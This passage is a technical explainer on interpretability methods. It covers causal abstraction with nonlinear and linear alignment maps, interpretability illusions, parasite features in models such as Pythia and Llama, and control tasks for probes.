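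Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, studied this problem in real models and found that it is rare. An unreachable output is even less likely in a task with only two outputs, such as hierarchical equality.

Earlier layers must also be able to produce every output. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that the standard blocks of GPT-style transformers can produce any vector, given a suitable input vector. Each block normalises its input, computes an adjustment from the result, and adds this to the original input. Normalisation limits the size of the adjustment, and a continuous function that moves every point by at most a fixed distance still reaches every point in the space. Attention and MLP layers by themselves can't always produce every vector.

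These arguments concern a map that can change the whole layer. A researcher who intervenes at one token position has fewer options. In the last layer, for example, changing any position except the final one has no effect on the next token.

### Countable inputs and sufficient size

Text satisfies the countability assumption because every prompt is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary. Digital images do too, since each pixel has a finite number of possible colours. The equality network takes vectors of real numbers, which are uncountable, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. But the proof uses countability mainly to guarantee that enough hidden states remain unused, and many networks with uncountable inputs may also leave enough unused.

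Hidden states on a computer are also countable. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 possible values, so one coordinate can't distinguish more states than that. Assigning more coordinates to each variable mostly solves this problem, since three 16-bit coordinates have about 281 trillion possible combinations.

The size requirement excludes some algorithms. An algorithm with 100 variables, each depending on the one before, needs 100 successive layers, so a 32-layer network is too shallow however wide it is. Most algorithms that researchers test have only one or two variables and easily meet the requirement.

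### What the theorem does not establish

The theorem guarantees that a suitable φ exists, but this φ need not be continuous. The construction can give two nearby hidden states very different codes. When there are only finitely many inputs and the layer has at least two neurons, however, a continuous φ always exists as well. In the two-input example, three coupling steps, the kind that make up a RevNet, are enough:

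| Hidden state | After step 1 | After step 2 | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1,0) | (−1,1) | (1,1) | (1,1) |
| (−2,0) | (−2,4) | (2,4) | (2,2) |
| (5,0) | (5,3) | (2,3) | (2,1) |
| (6,0) | (6,2) | (1,2) | (1,2) |

Steps 1 and 3 shift the second coordinate by an amount that depends on the first, and step 2 shifts the first by an amount that depends on the second. Each shift only has to be correct at two or four points, so any smooth function through those points works.

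With 81 inputs, the map must get 6,561 codes right, and that number grows with the square of the number of inputs. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a RevNet of a given size can represent such a map, or that gradient descent would find it.

Sutter and colleagues ran into this limit with the algorithm that copies the first object. The RevNet's IIA on its training data stayed below 55% when it was fitted to 1,280,000 examples, but rose above 99% when it was fitted to only 1,000. The RevNet could apparently memorise a small set of swaps but not a large one.

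A map that works on its training data may also fail on new inputs. The proof builds φ with complete knowledge of every input and of the network's response to every hidden state, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting, whereas a researcher has to fit φ to a sample. If φ works on inputs outside the sample, it must have captured some regularity in the network or the task, and the theorem doesn't explain where that regularity comes from. High IIA on new inputs is therefore better evidence that the network implements the algorithm than the existence of φ is, although the regularity may still come from the map's own computation.

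### The non-linear representation dilemma

If φ can be any bijection, the network can be matched to every algorithm that meets the theorem's assumptions, so a match doesn't help a researcher choose between those algorithms. The theorem no longer applies if φ must be linear, but the researcher can then miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly, such as the tokens in an onion code. A researcher who allows only some nonlinear maps must decide how much extra complexity to accept for a higher IIA.

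Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They argue that without the requirement that φ be linear, researchers have no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

The theorem implies that causal abstraction needs a further assumption about how networks represent information before a match can count as evidence. Geiger and colleagues similarly connect the question of linearity to the more general question of which operations on a network may count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. The theorem doesn't imply that networks store variables linearly, that every nonlinear match is spurious, or that a linear match is always genuine. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues argue that even rotations can find spurious variables.

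## Nonlinear maps fitted to untrained and incapable networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but a researcher still has to find one by training. Sutter and colleagues tested how easy that is by running alignment searches with increasingly flexible maps, including on networks with random weights and language models that had failed to learn the task. The theorem doesn't cover such networks, yet flexible maps often reached high IIA on them.

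### Hierarchical equality with random weights

The first experiments repeated the hierarchical equality study of Geiger and colleagues. Each object was a list of four random numbers, and the trained network was over 99% accurate. The team compared three kinds of map: the identity map, rotations and RevNets. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, so the search only had to choose which neurons to swap. It added them one at a time according to how much each lowered the loss. The team fitted each map to 1,280,000 swaps, scored it on 10,000 new ones, and repeated the process with ten random seeds.

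The identity map generally did worst. Rotations became less accurate by the third layer, while a ten-block RevNet was close to perfect in all three layers for both algorithms that use equalities. The RevNet can't simply have memorised the answers, because the test swaps were new. It was also too small to memorise the training set's 1,280,000 true-or-false answers, since its 5,600 or so parameters, stored as 32-bit numbers, hold only about 180,000 bits. It must have learned a rule that works on inputs in general.

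However, the network need not follow the rule. The team also fitted maps to the first layer before training and at several points during it. With random weights, the most flexible RevNet still scored over 80% in the best of five runs. Simpler maps caught up gradually as the network trained. In untrained networks, later layers were easier to match than earlier ones, possibly because less of the random network lies between a swap and the output, which makes the output easier to control. Rotations on trained networks show the opposite pattern.

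The exception was the algorithm that only copies the first object, where the RevNet could fit 1,000 training swaps but not the full 1,280,000. It had enough parameters to memorize a thousand answers, but fitting the full set required a general rule, which it didn't learn.

The rule is probably harder to find in this case because the variable is a list of four numbers instead of a truth value, and the map has to recover it accurately enough to compare it with the second object. Training also makes this harder, because the network moves inputs with the same two equalities close together. In line with this, some maps partly matched the first-object algorithm during the first half of training, especially in the third layer, but the match faded in the second half, so a half-trained network fitted this algorithm better than a competent one.

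In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues find such failures somewhat reassuring, noting that even multi-layer reversible networks (RevNets) could not learn the maps that the theorem guarantees exist. But the RevNets failed only on the first-object algorithm and matched the other two with little trouble.

### A network trained to follow a known algorithm

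For most networks, nobody knows which algorithm the network follows, so it is hard to tell whether a high IIA is misleading. Sutter and colleagues therefore used a second task, in which they could train the network to follow an algorithm they chose.

The input has six objects in three pairs. Let L, M and R stand for "the left pair matches", "the middle pair matches" and "the right pair matches". The correct output is

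(L and M) or (M and R),

which is always the same as

M and (L or R).

Each formula gives an algorithm with two variables. The first, And-Or-And, computes the variables "L and M" and "M and R". The second, And-Or, computes the variables "M" and "L or R".

The team trained a network with 24 neurons per layer to follow And-Or-And. They assigned 12 neurons in the second layer to each variable, swapped those neurons' values between inputs during training, and adjusted the network's weights until its outputs matched the algorithm's. They then froze the network and fitted alignment maps to it. In the second layer, rotations gave an IIA of about 100% for And-Or-And and only about 75% for And-Or, so the higher score correctly identified the algorithm the network had learned. RevNets scored almost 100% for both. When the team trained a network to follow And-Or instead, rotations gave about 65% for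 And-Or-And, and RevNets again matched both algorithms.

Suppose the RevNet has to match the wrong algorithm, And-Or, on two base inputs in which M is false. L is true in the first base, and L and R are both false in the second. If M is swapped in from a source where it is true, the output under And-Or should become true for the first base and stay false for the second. But "L and M" and "M and R" are false in both bases, so a layer that held only the And-Or-And variables could not tell them apart. The layer must contain some leftover information about L and R. The later layers have learned to ignore this information, but the RevNet uses it to build a variable that the network doesn't have.

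This is the paper's strongest evidence that a nonlinear map can find the wrong algorithm, because it doesn't depend on a guess about how the network works. It also shows that the problem also occurs in networks that can do the task, since both networks here were over 99.9% accurate.

### Language models that cannot do the task

The language model experiments used indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John in the benchmark described earlier. For example, the correct continuation of the prompt "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" is "Juana". The model's answer was whichever of the two names it assigned the higher probability, so guessing is right about half the time.

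The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. With A as the first name and B as the second, the mango sentence has the pattern ABBA, because Kristi is the giver and Juana the receiver. If Juana were the giver, the pattern would be ABAB. The algorithm outputs A for ABBA and B for ABAB. If we take the mango sentence as the base and replace its pattern with ABAB from the source sentence "Friends Tom and Ann found a coin. Tom gave it to", the output changes from Juana to Kristi. The names Tom and Ann don't affect the output, because only the pattern comes from the source.

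The team used Pythia language models in four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Pythia's developers also published copies of the models saved at many points during training. The team fitted each map to a million swaps at the model's middle layer, with half of the layer's coordinates assigned to the variable. That is a large share for a variable with two values, since each yes-or-no variable in Alpaca had taken up 5% to 10% of the coordinates.

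Only the two larger models learned the task, but RevNets reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialized models of every size. They could also match the algorithm to the fully trained 31M and 70M models, but less accurately. Training had therefore made these two models harder to match without teaching them the task. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, the hidden states of small models come to point in similar directions, which makes the information in them harder to extract.

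In the untrained models, the map is clearly doing the task. When the base and source both have the pattern ABBA, the swap replaces a value in the algorithm with the same value, so nothing should change. But an untrained model chooses the wrong name about half the time without a swap, and an IIA of 100% means it always chooses the right one after the swap, so the swap corrects the model's mistakes. As in the theorem's construction, the map can decode the mixed coordinates to a hidden state that makes the later layers produce the right name.

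As the 410M model trained, shallower maps became sufficient. A RevNet with eight blocks was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including the first, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A RevNet with four blocks did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000, when the model may have been relying on word frequency and mostly ignoring the context. RevNets with one or two blocks became perfect only later in training, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model.

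IIA can also be low for reasons unrelated to the model. The team repeated part of the experiment on five more 410M models trained from different random seeds. One of them learned the task, but no map the team tried could match it to the algorithm. The team suspects the map wasn't trained well enough, which is plausible given how abruptly these maps learn. For the untrained 31M model, the map's loss barely moved between steps 4,000 and 6,000, then suddenly dropped. A researcher who had stopped at step 6,000 of the run's roughly 7,800 steps would have concluded that there was no match.

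### Testing the map on new names

In the main experiments, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. The team therefore fitted new maps to the 410M model using one set of names and tested them on another. For the model with random weights, they could no longer find a map that worked, even a complex one. For the fully trained model, the RevNet's IIA was still perfect and the rotation's was reasonably high.

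The paper's discussion section mentions only the failure, as if it applied to the task in general. The appendix shows that the failure occurred only with random weights, which makes the test more useful. With the RevNet, a model that could do the task and one that couldn't both got perfect scores on familiar names, but their scores differed on new names.

In hierarchical equality, practically every test object was new, and RevNets still scored over 80% on random weights. Each object was a list of four numbers within a small range, so after more than a million examples, any new object was close to ones the map had already seen. The answer was also always true or false. New names, by contrast, caused a failure because an untrained language model represents each name by a random vector with hundreds of coordinates, so learning where "Juana" lies does not help the map locate "Tom". The map must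 also make the model output the new name, and it has never learned which hidden states do that.

Using a trained model probably removes most of this difficulty. If the model already treats names alike and can copy whichever one the pattern picks out, the map only has to change the pattern, which it can do without encoding the names.

In the same paper, Geiger and colleagues argue that this kind of generalisation is what makes an explanation good. A child who has really learned to compare relations between shapes and faces should still succeed when arrows replace the faces. Testing on new names is a modest version of that test. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model size. The team didn't report the same test for the trained 31M and 70M models, which would show whether new names also reveal when a model has learned a lot of English but not this task.

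### Do the results favour linear representations?

On the 410M model, the rotation's IIA rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the eight-block RevNet's IIA was near its maximum throughout. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they cannot formally justify the inference. They also note that the rotation's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so the rotation may have learned some of the task too.

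A simpler explanation for the pattern is that a rotation may be too inflexible to solve the task alone, so it can succeed only when the network already computes most of the solution. Its IIA would then track how well the network performs the task, whether or not networks usually store variables linearly. The shallow RevNets support this explanation because they are nonlinear, yet they too reached perfect IIA only as the model trained. The deep RevNets differed from the shallow ones in being more flexible.

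A rotation's IIA doesn't always track how well the network performs the task, either. For a network trained in the ordinary way on the six-object task, the rotation's IIA for And-Or-And rose early in training and then fell in the last two layers, while the RevNet's stayed near 100%. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the network may have stored the two variables linearly at first and nonlinearly later. If so, the rotation missed variables that were still there. But the scores are also compatible with the network having stopped using the variables and the RevNet rebuilding them from what remained, as it did in the network trained to follow And-Or.

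## How linear maps can find variables the network does not use

A rotation can produce a working variable that the network never uses. To do this, the rotation needs one direction along which the inputs differ and another that can change the output. Rotations looked safer than RevNets in the experiments above, though, because they mostly succeeded only once a network had learned the task.

Suppose a layer stores the gender and grammatical number of a sentence's subject as two coordinates. The later layers do not use gender, and produce a plural verb such as "are" when the number coordinate is above 0. The hidden state is (−1, −0.5) for "man" and (1, −0.5) for "woman", so both nouns get a singular verb.

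We take "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, and look for a variable along the diagonal (1,1)/√2. The source minus the base is (2,0), and its projection onto the diagonal is (1,1). Adding this to the base gives (0, 0.5), so the verb becomes plural. If we reverse the roles, we get (0, −1.5) and the verb stays singular. In both cases the network behaves as if feminine subjects took plural verbs, although "woman" gets a singular verb without an intervention.

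The two nouns differ only in gender, but a swap along the diagonal changes both gender and number. Number changes by half of the gender difference, and the later layers do use number.

### A disconnected direction and a dormant one

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls a version of this effect an interpretability illusion. In that version, the direction that separates the inputs is disconnected, meaning that no change along it affects the output. The other direction is dormant, meaning that the hidden state hardly varies along it between ordinary inputs, but moving the hidden state along it would change the output. Swapping either direction alone has little or no effect, because the disconnected one doesn't affect the output and the dormant one has nearly the same value in the base and the source. Swapping along the diagonal between them does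 change the output, because the difference between the base and the source in the disconnected direction moves the hidden state along the dormant one.

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number. For an input x, the hidden state is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant (always 0), and the third carries the number to the output. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the third neuron gives (1,0,5) and an output of 5. Swapping the component along (1,1,0)/√2 instead gives (3,2,1) and also an output of 5.

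Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in the language model GPT-2 Small, using indirect object identification, a task in which a sentence repeats one of two names and the model completes it with the other. Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The signal travels through the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

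The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but had seemed to contribute almost nothing. It has 3,072 neurons, and an output matrix turns their activations into the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. At least three-quarters of the MLP's dimensions therefore have no effect on any later layer. These dimensions form the matrix's null space, and the dimensions perpendicular to them form its row space.

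Makelov and colleagues used DAS to fit one direction inside this MLP and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They then swapped the activity along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The table shows how much each swap reduced the correct name's lead over the other name in the model's output, as an average percentage. A value above 100% means that the other name leads on average, as it should if the swap changes the name order.

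| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that three key heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

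Most of the MLP direction's effect comes from a part that does not reach any later layer. Swapping the whole MLP, which includes this direction, slightly strengthened the original answer. The direction in the residual stream does well on both tests. It is also close to the direction that most strongly shifts the later heads' attention between the names, with a cosine similarity of 0.78 (1 means identical directions).

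Increasing the number of DAS coordinates in the MLP to 100 didn't remove the effect's dependence on the null space. The swap then removed 62% of the preference and flipped 13% of the answers.

As a control, Makelov and colleagues also fitted a direction inside an MLP with random weights and added the change produced by each swap to the real MLP's output. The effect was even larger than before, so DAS can find such a direction even when the MLP has learned nothing.

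They expect these directions to be common. An MLP between two communicating parts of a model receives the information they exchange through the residual stream, and its output matrix can usually write in the direction the later part reads. They therefore recommend searching the residual stream itself, because signals from earlier layers cannot bypass a swap made there.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, dispute both the evidence and the word "illusion". They point out that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, although GPT-2 gets about 92% of the sentences right, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. Their own search gave almost the same figures, with an IIA of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream.

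They also argue that the share of preference removed can be misleading. For example, a swap that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference without changing the answer. But GPT-2's preference was much stronger. The average odds were around 33 to 1 in favour of the correct name, and the swap in the MLP reduced them to roughly 6 or 7 to 1. Several heads contribute to the signal, so a single component with an effect of this size could matter even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

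The reply is more persuasive about a second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. There, Makelov and colleagues fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts, for example to make the model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The directions worked, but lost their effect without their null-space parts. As Wu and colleagues note, a direction fitted to one pair can simply memorise it, and the algorithm it matches only has to return the source's answer. In the conference version of the original paper, which has the same title, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) suggest that the effect is strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. (Atticus Geiger, one of the developers of DAS, is an author of both this version and the reply.)

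The factual experiment still implies that a successful edit doesn't show where a model stores a fact. ROME, a model-editing method, changes a fact by making a small edit to one MLP's output matrix. Earlier work had found that the edit can succeed in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, these edits closely resemble interventions along a single direction that depend almost entirely on the null space.

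The main disagreement is about what a null-space part proves. Wu and colleagues argue that natural hidden states usually vary within the null space as well, so a genuine variable's direction may overlap it. They apply the null-space test to the copying network's third neuron, which both sides accept as genuine. Its row-space part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using this vector for the swap raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject a genuine variable.

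However, this calculation uses a vector shorter than 1, so it transfers only a fraction of the difference. Makelov and colleagues rescale the vector to length 1 in their test. If we do the same here, the hidden state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but rescaling removes it. The test doesn't support Makelov and colleagues here either, because the spurious diagonal also passes after rescaling. The output is a single number, so the row space has only one direction, and the row-space part of every direction that affects the output lies along it.

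Both sides agree that the copying network has more than one valid description. In suitably rotated coordinates, it computes x − x + x. One coordinate carries a copy of the input along the diagonal, another cancels it, and the third neuron supplies the remaining copy. Wu and colleagues see the two copies as two correct abstractions of one network. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in this example, but argue that a similar change of coordinates in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream. They also find it implausible that so many MLPs contain meaningful signals that cancel almost exactly.

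Makelov and colleagues therefore have to assume that MLPs and attention heads are the right units for an explanation, and that a network does not use a signal if another signal always cancels it. Causal abstraction supplies neither assumption. Wu and colleagues don't need them because they treat an abstraction as a description of how the network behaves under a given set of swaps. But on that view, a successful swap doesn't establish what the network uses when nobody intervenes.

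On that narrower question, Makelov and colleagues have the better case for GPT-2's MLP. Their control with random weights is strong evidence that the effect doesn't reflect anything the MLP learned, and Wu and colleagues don't address this control. Still, Wu and colleagues are right that overlap with the null space doesn't by itself show that a variable is spurious.

### When a swap creates an unnatural hidden state

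Grant and colleagues treat the illusion as part of a wider problem, which is that interventions often create hidden states outside the range that real inputs produce. They call this problem divergent representations. Moving a state along a dormant direction always takes it outside that range, because states hardly vary along that direction in ordinary runs. In the gender example, the edited state (0, 0.5) has a gender value that neither noun has.

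Some divergence is almost unavoidable. Suppose the natural hidden states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The states (1,0) and (0,1) lie on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1,1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that enough swaps will produce a state outside almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates.

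They also tested three methods on real models: adding the average difference between two groups of hidden states, rebuilding hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping with Boundless DAS. All three produced hidden states further from the natural distribution than natural samples were from each other.

Divergence can be harmless. A change in the null space of the next matrix doesn't affect that matrix's output, and if later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, it doesn't matter whether a swap sets it to 0.5 or 5. But whether a change is harmless depends on the claim being tested. A null-space change alters the individual products that add up to the matrix's output, so it could mislead a researcher who wants to explain particular weights.

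Grant and colleagues call the harmful cases pernicious and describe two kinds. In one, the edited state activates a pathway that natural states don't use, and the output happens to confirm the hypothesis. In the other, the swap changes some behaviour that the test doesn't measure. For example, if a network also used gender to choose pronouns, the state (0, 0.5) might give the expected verb but the wrong pronoun later, which a test of verbs alone would not detect.

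The researchers reduce divergence by adding the counterfactual latent loss, which Grant introduced with *Model Alignment Search*, to the training loss. The ordinary DAS loss depends only on the output after a swap, while the added term penalises differences between edited hidden states and natural ones. In the Boundless DAS experiment on Alpaca, it reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. A modified version that applies the penalty only along the coordinates assigned to variables improved swaps on unfamiliar kinds of input in small synthetic tasks. The researchers present it as a first step towards more reliable interventions.

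Requiring edited states to look natural wouldn't rule out every spurious variable. A general linear map can copy the source's gender into the base and also add half of the gender difference to the number coordinate. With "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, the result is (1, 0.5), a plausible hidden state for "women". This edit makes the verb plural, even though gender has no effect on the verb in ordinary runs.

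### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues call this kind of spurious variable a parasite feature. It combines a discriminative direction, which separates inputs by some property, with a steering direction, along which changes predictably affect the output. The two directions are causally independent in the network, and only the alignment map connects them.

This definition is broader than the illusion in GPT-2's MLP. A discriminative direction doesn't have to be disconnected. For example, a model may use gender for pronouns even if gender has no effect on verbs. A steering direction doesn't have to be dormant either. Grammatical number, for example, varies in ordinary sentences. The two directions also don't have to be perpendicular.

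Sutter and colleagues prove that a general linear map can join two such directions if the inputs form groups that are tight enough and far enough apart. Suppose masculine nouns have gender values between −1.1 and −0.9, and feminine nouns have values between 0.9 and 1.1. All these nouns have a number value of −0.5, and the verb is reliably plural when the number value is above 0.1 and singular when it is below −0.1. Let k be the amount by which the map changes number for each unit of difference in gender.

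- A swap between genders changes number by at least 1.8k. To make the verb plural, this must exceed 0.6, the distance from −0.5 to 0.1, so k must be above 0.33.
- A swap within one gender changes number by at most 0.2k. To keep the verb singular, this must be less than 0.4, the distance from −0.5 to −0.1, so k must be below 2.

Any k between 0.33 and 2 works. In general, a suitable k exists when

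gap / spread > (reach + threshold) / (2 × separation).

The gap (0.4) is the smallest distance between a hidden state and a steering threshold, and the spread (0.2) is the largest difference within one group along the discriminative direction. The reach (0.5) is how far the hidden states extend from zero along the steering direction, and the threshold is 0.1. The separation (0.9) is how far each group stays from zero along the discriminative direction. The condition holds because 2 is greater than 0.33.

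The proof also assumes that the network's output already matches the algorithm's, as does the theorem for unrestricted maps. The formula leaves this out. The gender example violates the assumption if the algorithm requires a plural verb after every feminine noun. In their experiment on gender and verbs, Sutter and colleagues avoid this problem by training same-gender swaps to leave the output unchanged.

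### What a rotation can still do

A rotation restricts the values k can take. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular, and the swap is along a line between them at an angle α to the discriminative direction. The swap then converts a share cos α × sin α of the difference along the discriminative direction into a change along the other. This share peaks at one half, when α is 45 degrees. Makelov and colleagues had proved the same result for disconnected and dormant directions.

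Rotations therefore need inputs that lie further apart. Sutter and colleagues prove that a rotation can produce a parasite feature if the separation is greater than the reach plus the threshold, and if the spreads within a group along the two directions add up to less than twice the gap. (The published proof subtracts the steering direction from the discriminative one, which pushes the output the wrong way. Adding them gives the intended result under the same conditions.)

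The nouns above meet both conditions, since 0.9 is greater than 0.6 and 0.2 is less than 0.8. But if the gender values were −0.4 and 0.4, they would differ by only 0.8. A rotation could then raise number by at most 0.4, from −0.5 to −0.1, which is not enough to make the verb plural. A general linear map with k = 1 would raise number to 0.3, which is enough.

### Gender and verbs in language models

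To look for parasite features in real models, Sutter and colleagues used the map described earlier, which adds a 2×2 matrix to a rotation and swaps one coordinate. They first tried to make a singular subject's gender control the verb in Pythia-1B. In a sentence beginning "The man next to the counter", swapping in the value from "woman" was meant to make "are" more likely than "is". They fitted the map to 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 others. The map had a strong effect on the verb in many layers, and the largest was in layer 4. Rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect.

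Other models gave mixed results. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the more flexible map multiplied the odds of the intended verb by about 17, compared with about 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation did slightly better, multiplying the odds by about 13, compared with about 12 for the more flexible map. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether this rotation found a parasite feature, but that seems the most likely explanation, because English has no rule that makes verbs plural after feminine singular subjects.

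They also used a sentence's topic to control how Llama 3.1 8B judged its sentiment. For example, swapping the topic of "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" into a similar sentence about a concert was meant to make the model more likely to call the concert sentence negative. The model should judge sentiment by the adjectives, which are positive in both sentences. Yet swaps between food and entertainment multiplied the odds of the intended answer by about 37, on words that weren't in the map's training data.

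The experiments on gender and verbs took place in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had recommended as a safer place to search. The map can still join two unrelated directions there, even though earlier layers can't bypass the swap.

### The carry in two-digit addition

Nobody would seriously propose that gender controls verbs in this way. Researchers could more easily be misled about the carry, because the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark had proposed it as a variable that language models might use, and rotations had failed to find it reliably in Llama 3.1 8B.

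For example, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The map with the 2×2 matrix could make this change, but rotations could not. It worked best in the residual stream at layer 20. This would seem to show that Llama uses a carry and that rotations are slightly too inflexible to find it.

Sutter and colleagues then trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by amounts other than 10. With a change of 3, for example, the same swap should turn 91 into 88. The maps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every amount from 1 to 9. No sensible method of addition subtracts 3 because there is no carry, so the success with 10 is poor evidence that Llama uses a carry.

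The choice of layer suggests the same conclusion. Feucht and colleagues had found that, at the last token, the answer becomes easy to swap immediately after layer 18. At layer 20, the steering direction may therefore change the finished answer directly, without using a carry.

### Mapping the two coordinates

Because the 2×2 matrix acts on only two coordinates, Sutter and colleagues could plot how those coordinates affect the output. For each point in the plane, they took a random test prompt, set its two coordinates to that point, and recorded how the output changed. They call this plot an intervention landscape.

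In the landscapes for gender and the carry, the two groups of inputs were separated along one diagonal, and the output changed along the other. All the original prompts lay in a region where the output didn't change. This implies that replacing both coordinates of a carry prompt with those of a no-carry prompt would usually leave its answer unchanged. Replacing only one coordinate moves it to a part of the plane where neither group lies, and the answer changes. Similarly, swapping part of GPT-2's MLP weakened the model's preference for the correct name, but swapping all of it did not.

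As a control, they fitted the same kind of map to subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B. In layer 2, singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produced verbs of the same number. A single direction could both separate the subjects and change the verbs, so the landscape was as expected for a variable the model does use.

The position of the prompts is a more reliable sign than the right angle between the two diagonals, because the 2×2 matrix can stretch and skew the plane, changing its angles.

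### Deleting the coordinates

In the last test, an ablation, Sutter and colleagues deleted the plane found for the carry by projecting each hidden state onto the directions perpendicular to it. Llama's accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they deleted ten random planes instead, one at a time, accuracy averaged 99.12%.

This plane may matter slightly more than a random one, but the model can add almost perfectly without it. If the plane held a carry that later layers needed, we would expect many more mistakes. As with amnesic probing, the evidence isn't conclusive, because later layers may have compensated by using a copy of the carry stored elsewhere.

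Calling a feature a parasite also depends on its two directions being causally independent, which Sutter and colleagues define only informally. They suggest two signs that should usually be enough. First, the two properties are unrelated in the data, as a subject's gender and its verb's number are in English. Second, the directions don't interact inside the network, so moving along the discriminative direction doesn't change where the output switches along the steering direction.

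The carry is harder to judge than gender because it affects the tens digit in ordinary arithmetic, so the case against it depends on the landscape, the success with other amounts, and the ablation. Together, these are strong evidence that Llama doesn't use this plane to carry the one, although it might still represent a carry elsewhere or nonlinearly.

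## Weighing a map's success against its flexibility

When an alignment map reaches a high IIA, the network may have the hypothesised variable, or the map may be flexible enough to build one from whatever the hidden states contain. To tell these apart, we need to estimate how high IIA would have been if the network lacked the variable. Researchers faced almost the same problem with probes, and in 2019 and 2020 they proposed several ways to correct a probe's accuracy for its flexibility.

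### Control tasks for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison they invented a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets one of the same 45 tags at random and keeps it in every sentence. "Dog" might always be an adverb, for example. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only learn them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is

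selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden neurons could have memorised most of its answers, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal.

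Selectivity also differed between two representations on which accuracy was nearly equal. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word vectors, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the ELMo layer and 20.6 on the untrained network.

Control tasks soon attracted criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in a control task, so the control rewards memorisation and doesn't look much like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on random tags. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. One explanation is that the hidden states make each word's identity easy to read, and a control task requires little else.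 A high control score can therefore reflect the hidden states as well as the probe.

A control is most useful when it targets a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often at earlier positions, so a probe could do well using position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which keeps position equally informative but removes any other link between the states and the labels. All 50 probes in the main results did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

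### Description length and frontiers

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, evaluated probes by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels instead of by accuracy. Suppose two people have the same hidden states but only one has the labels, and she wants to send them to the other. If both have a probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.015 bits when p is 0.99. But the receiver does not start with the trained probe, so the total also includes the bits needed to convey it.

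One way to include this cost is the online code. The sender transmits a first block of labels without a probe, both people train the same probe on that block, and they use it to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until the receiver has all the labels. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code. The variational code instead charges for the probe's weights directly:

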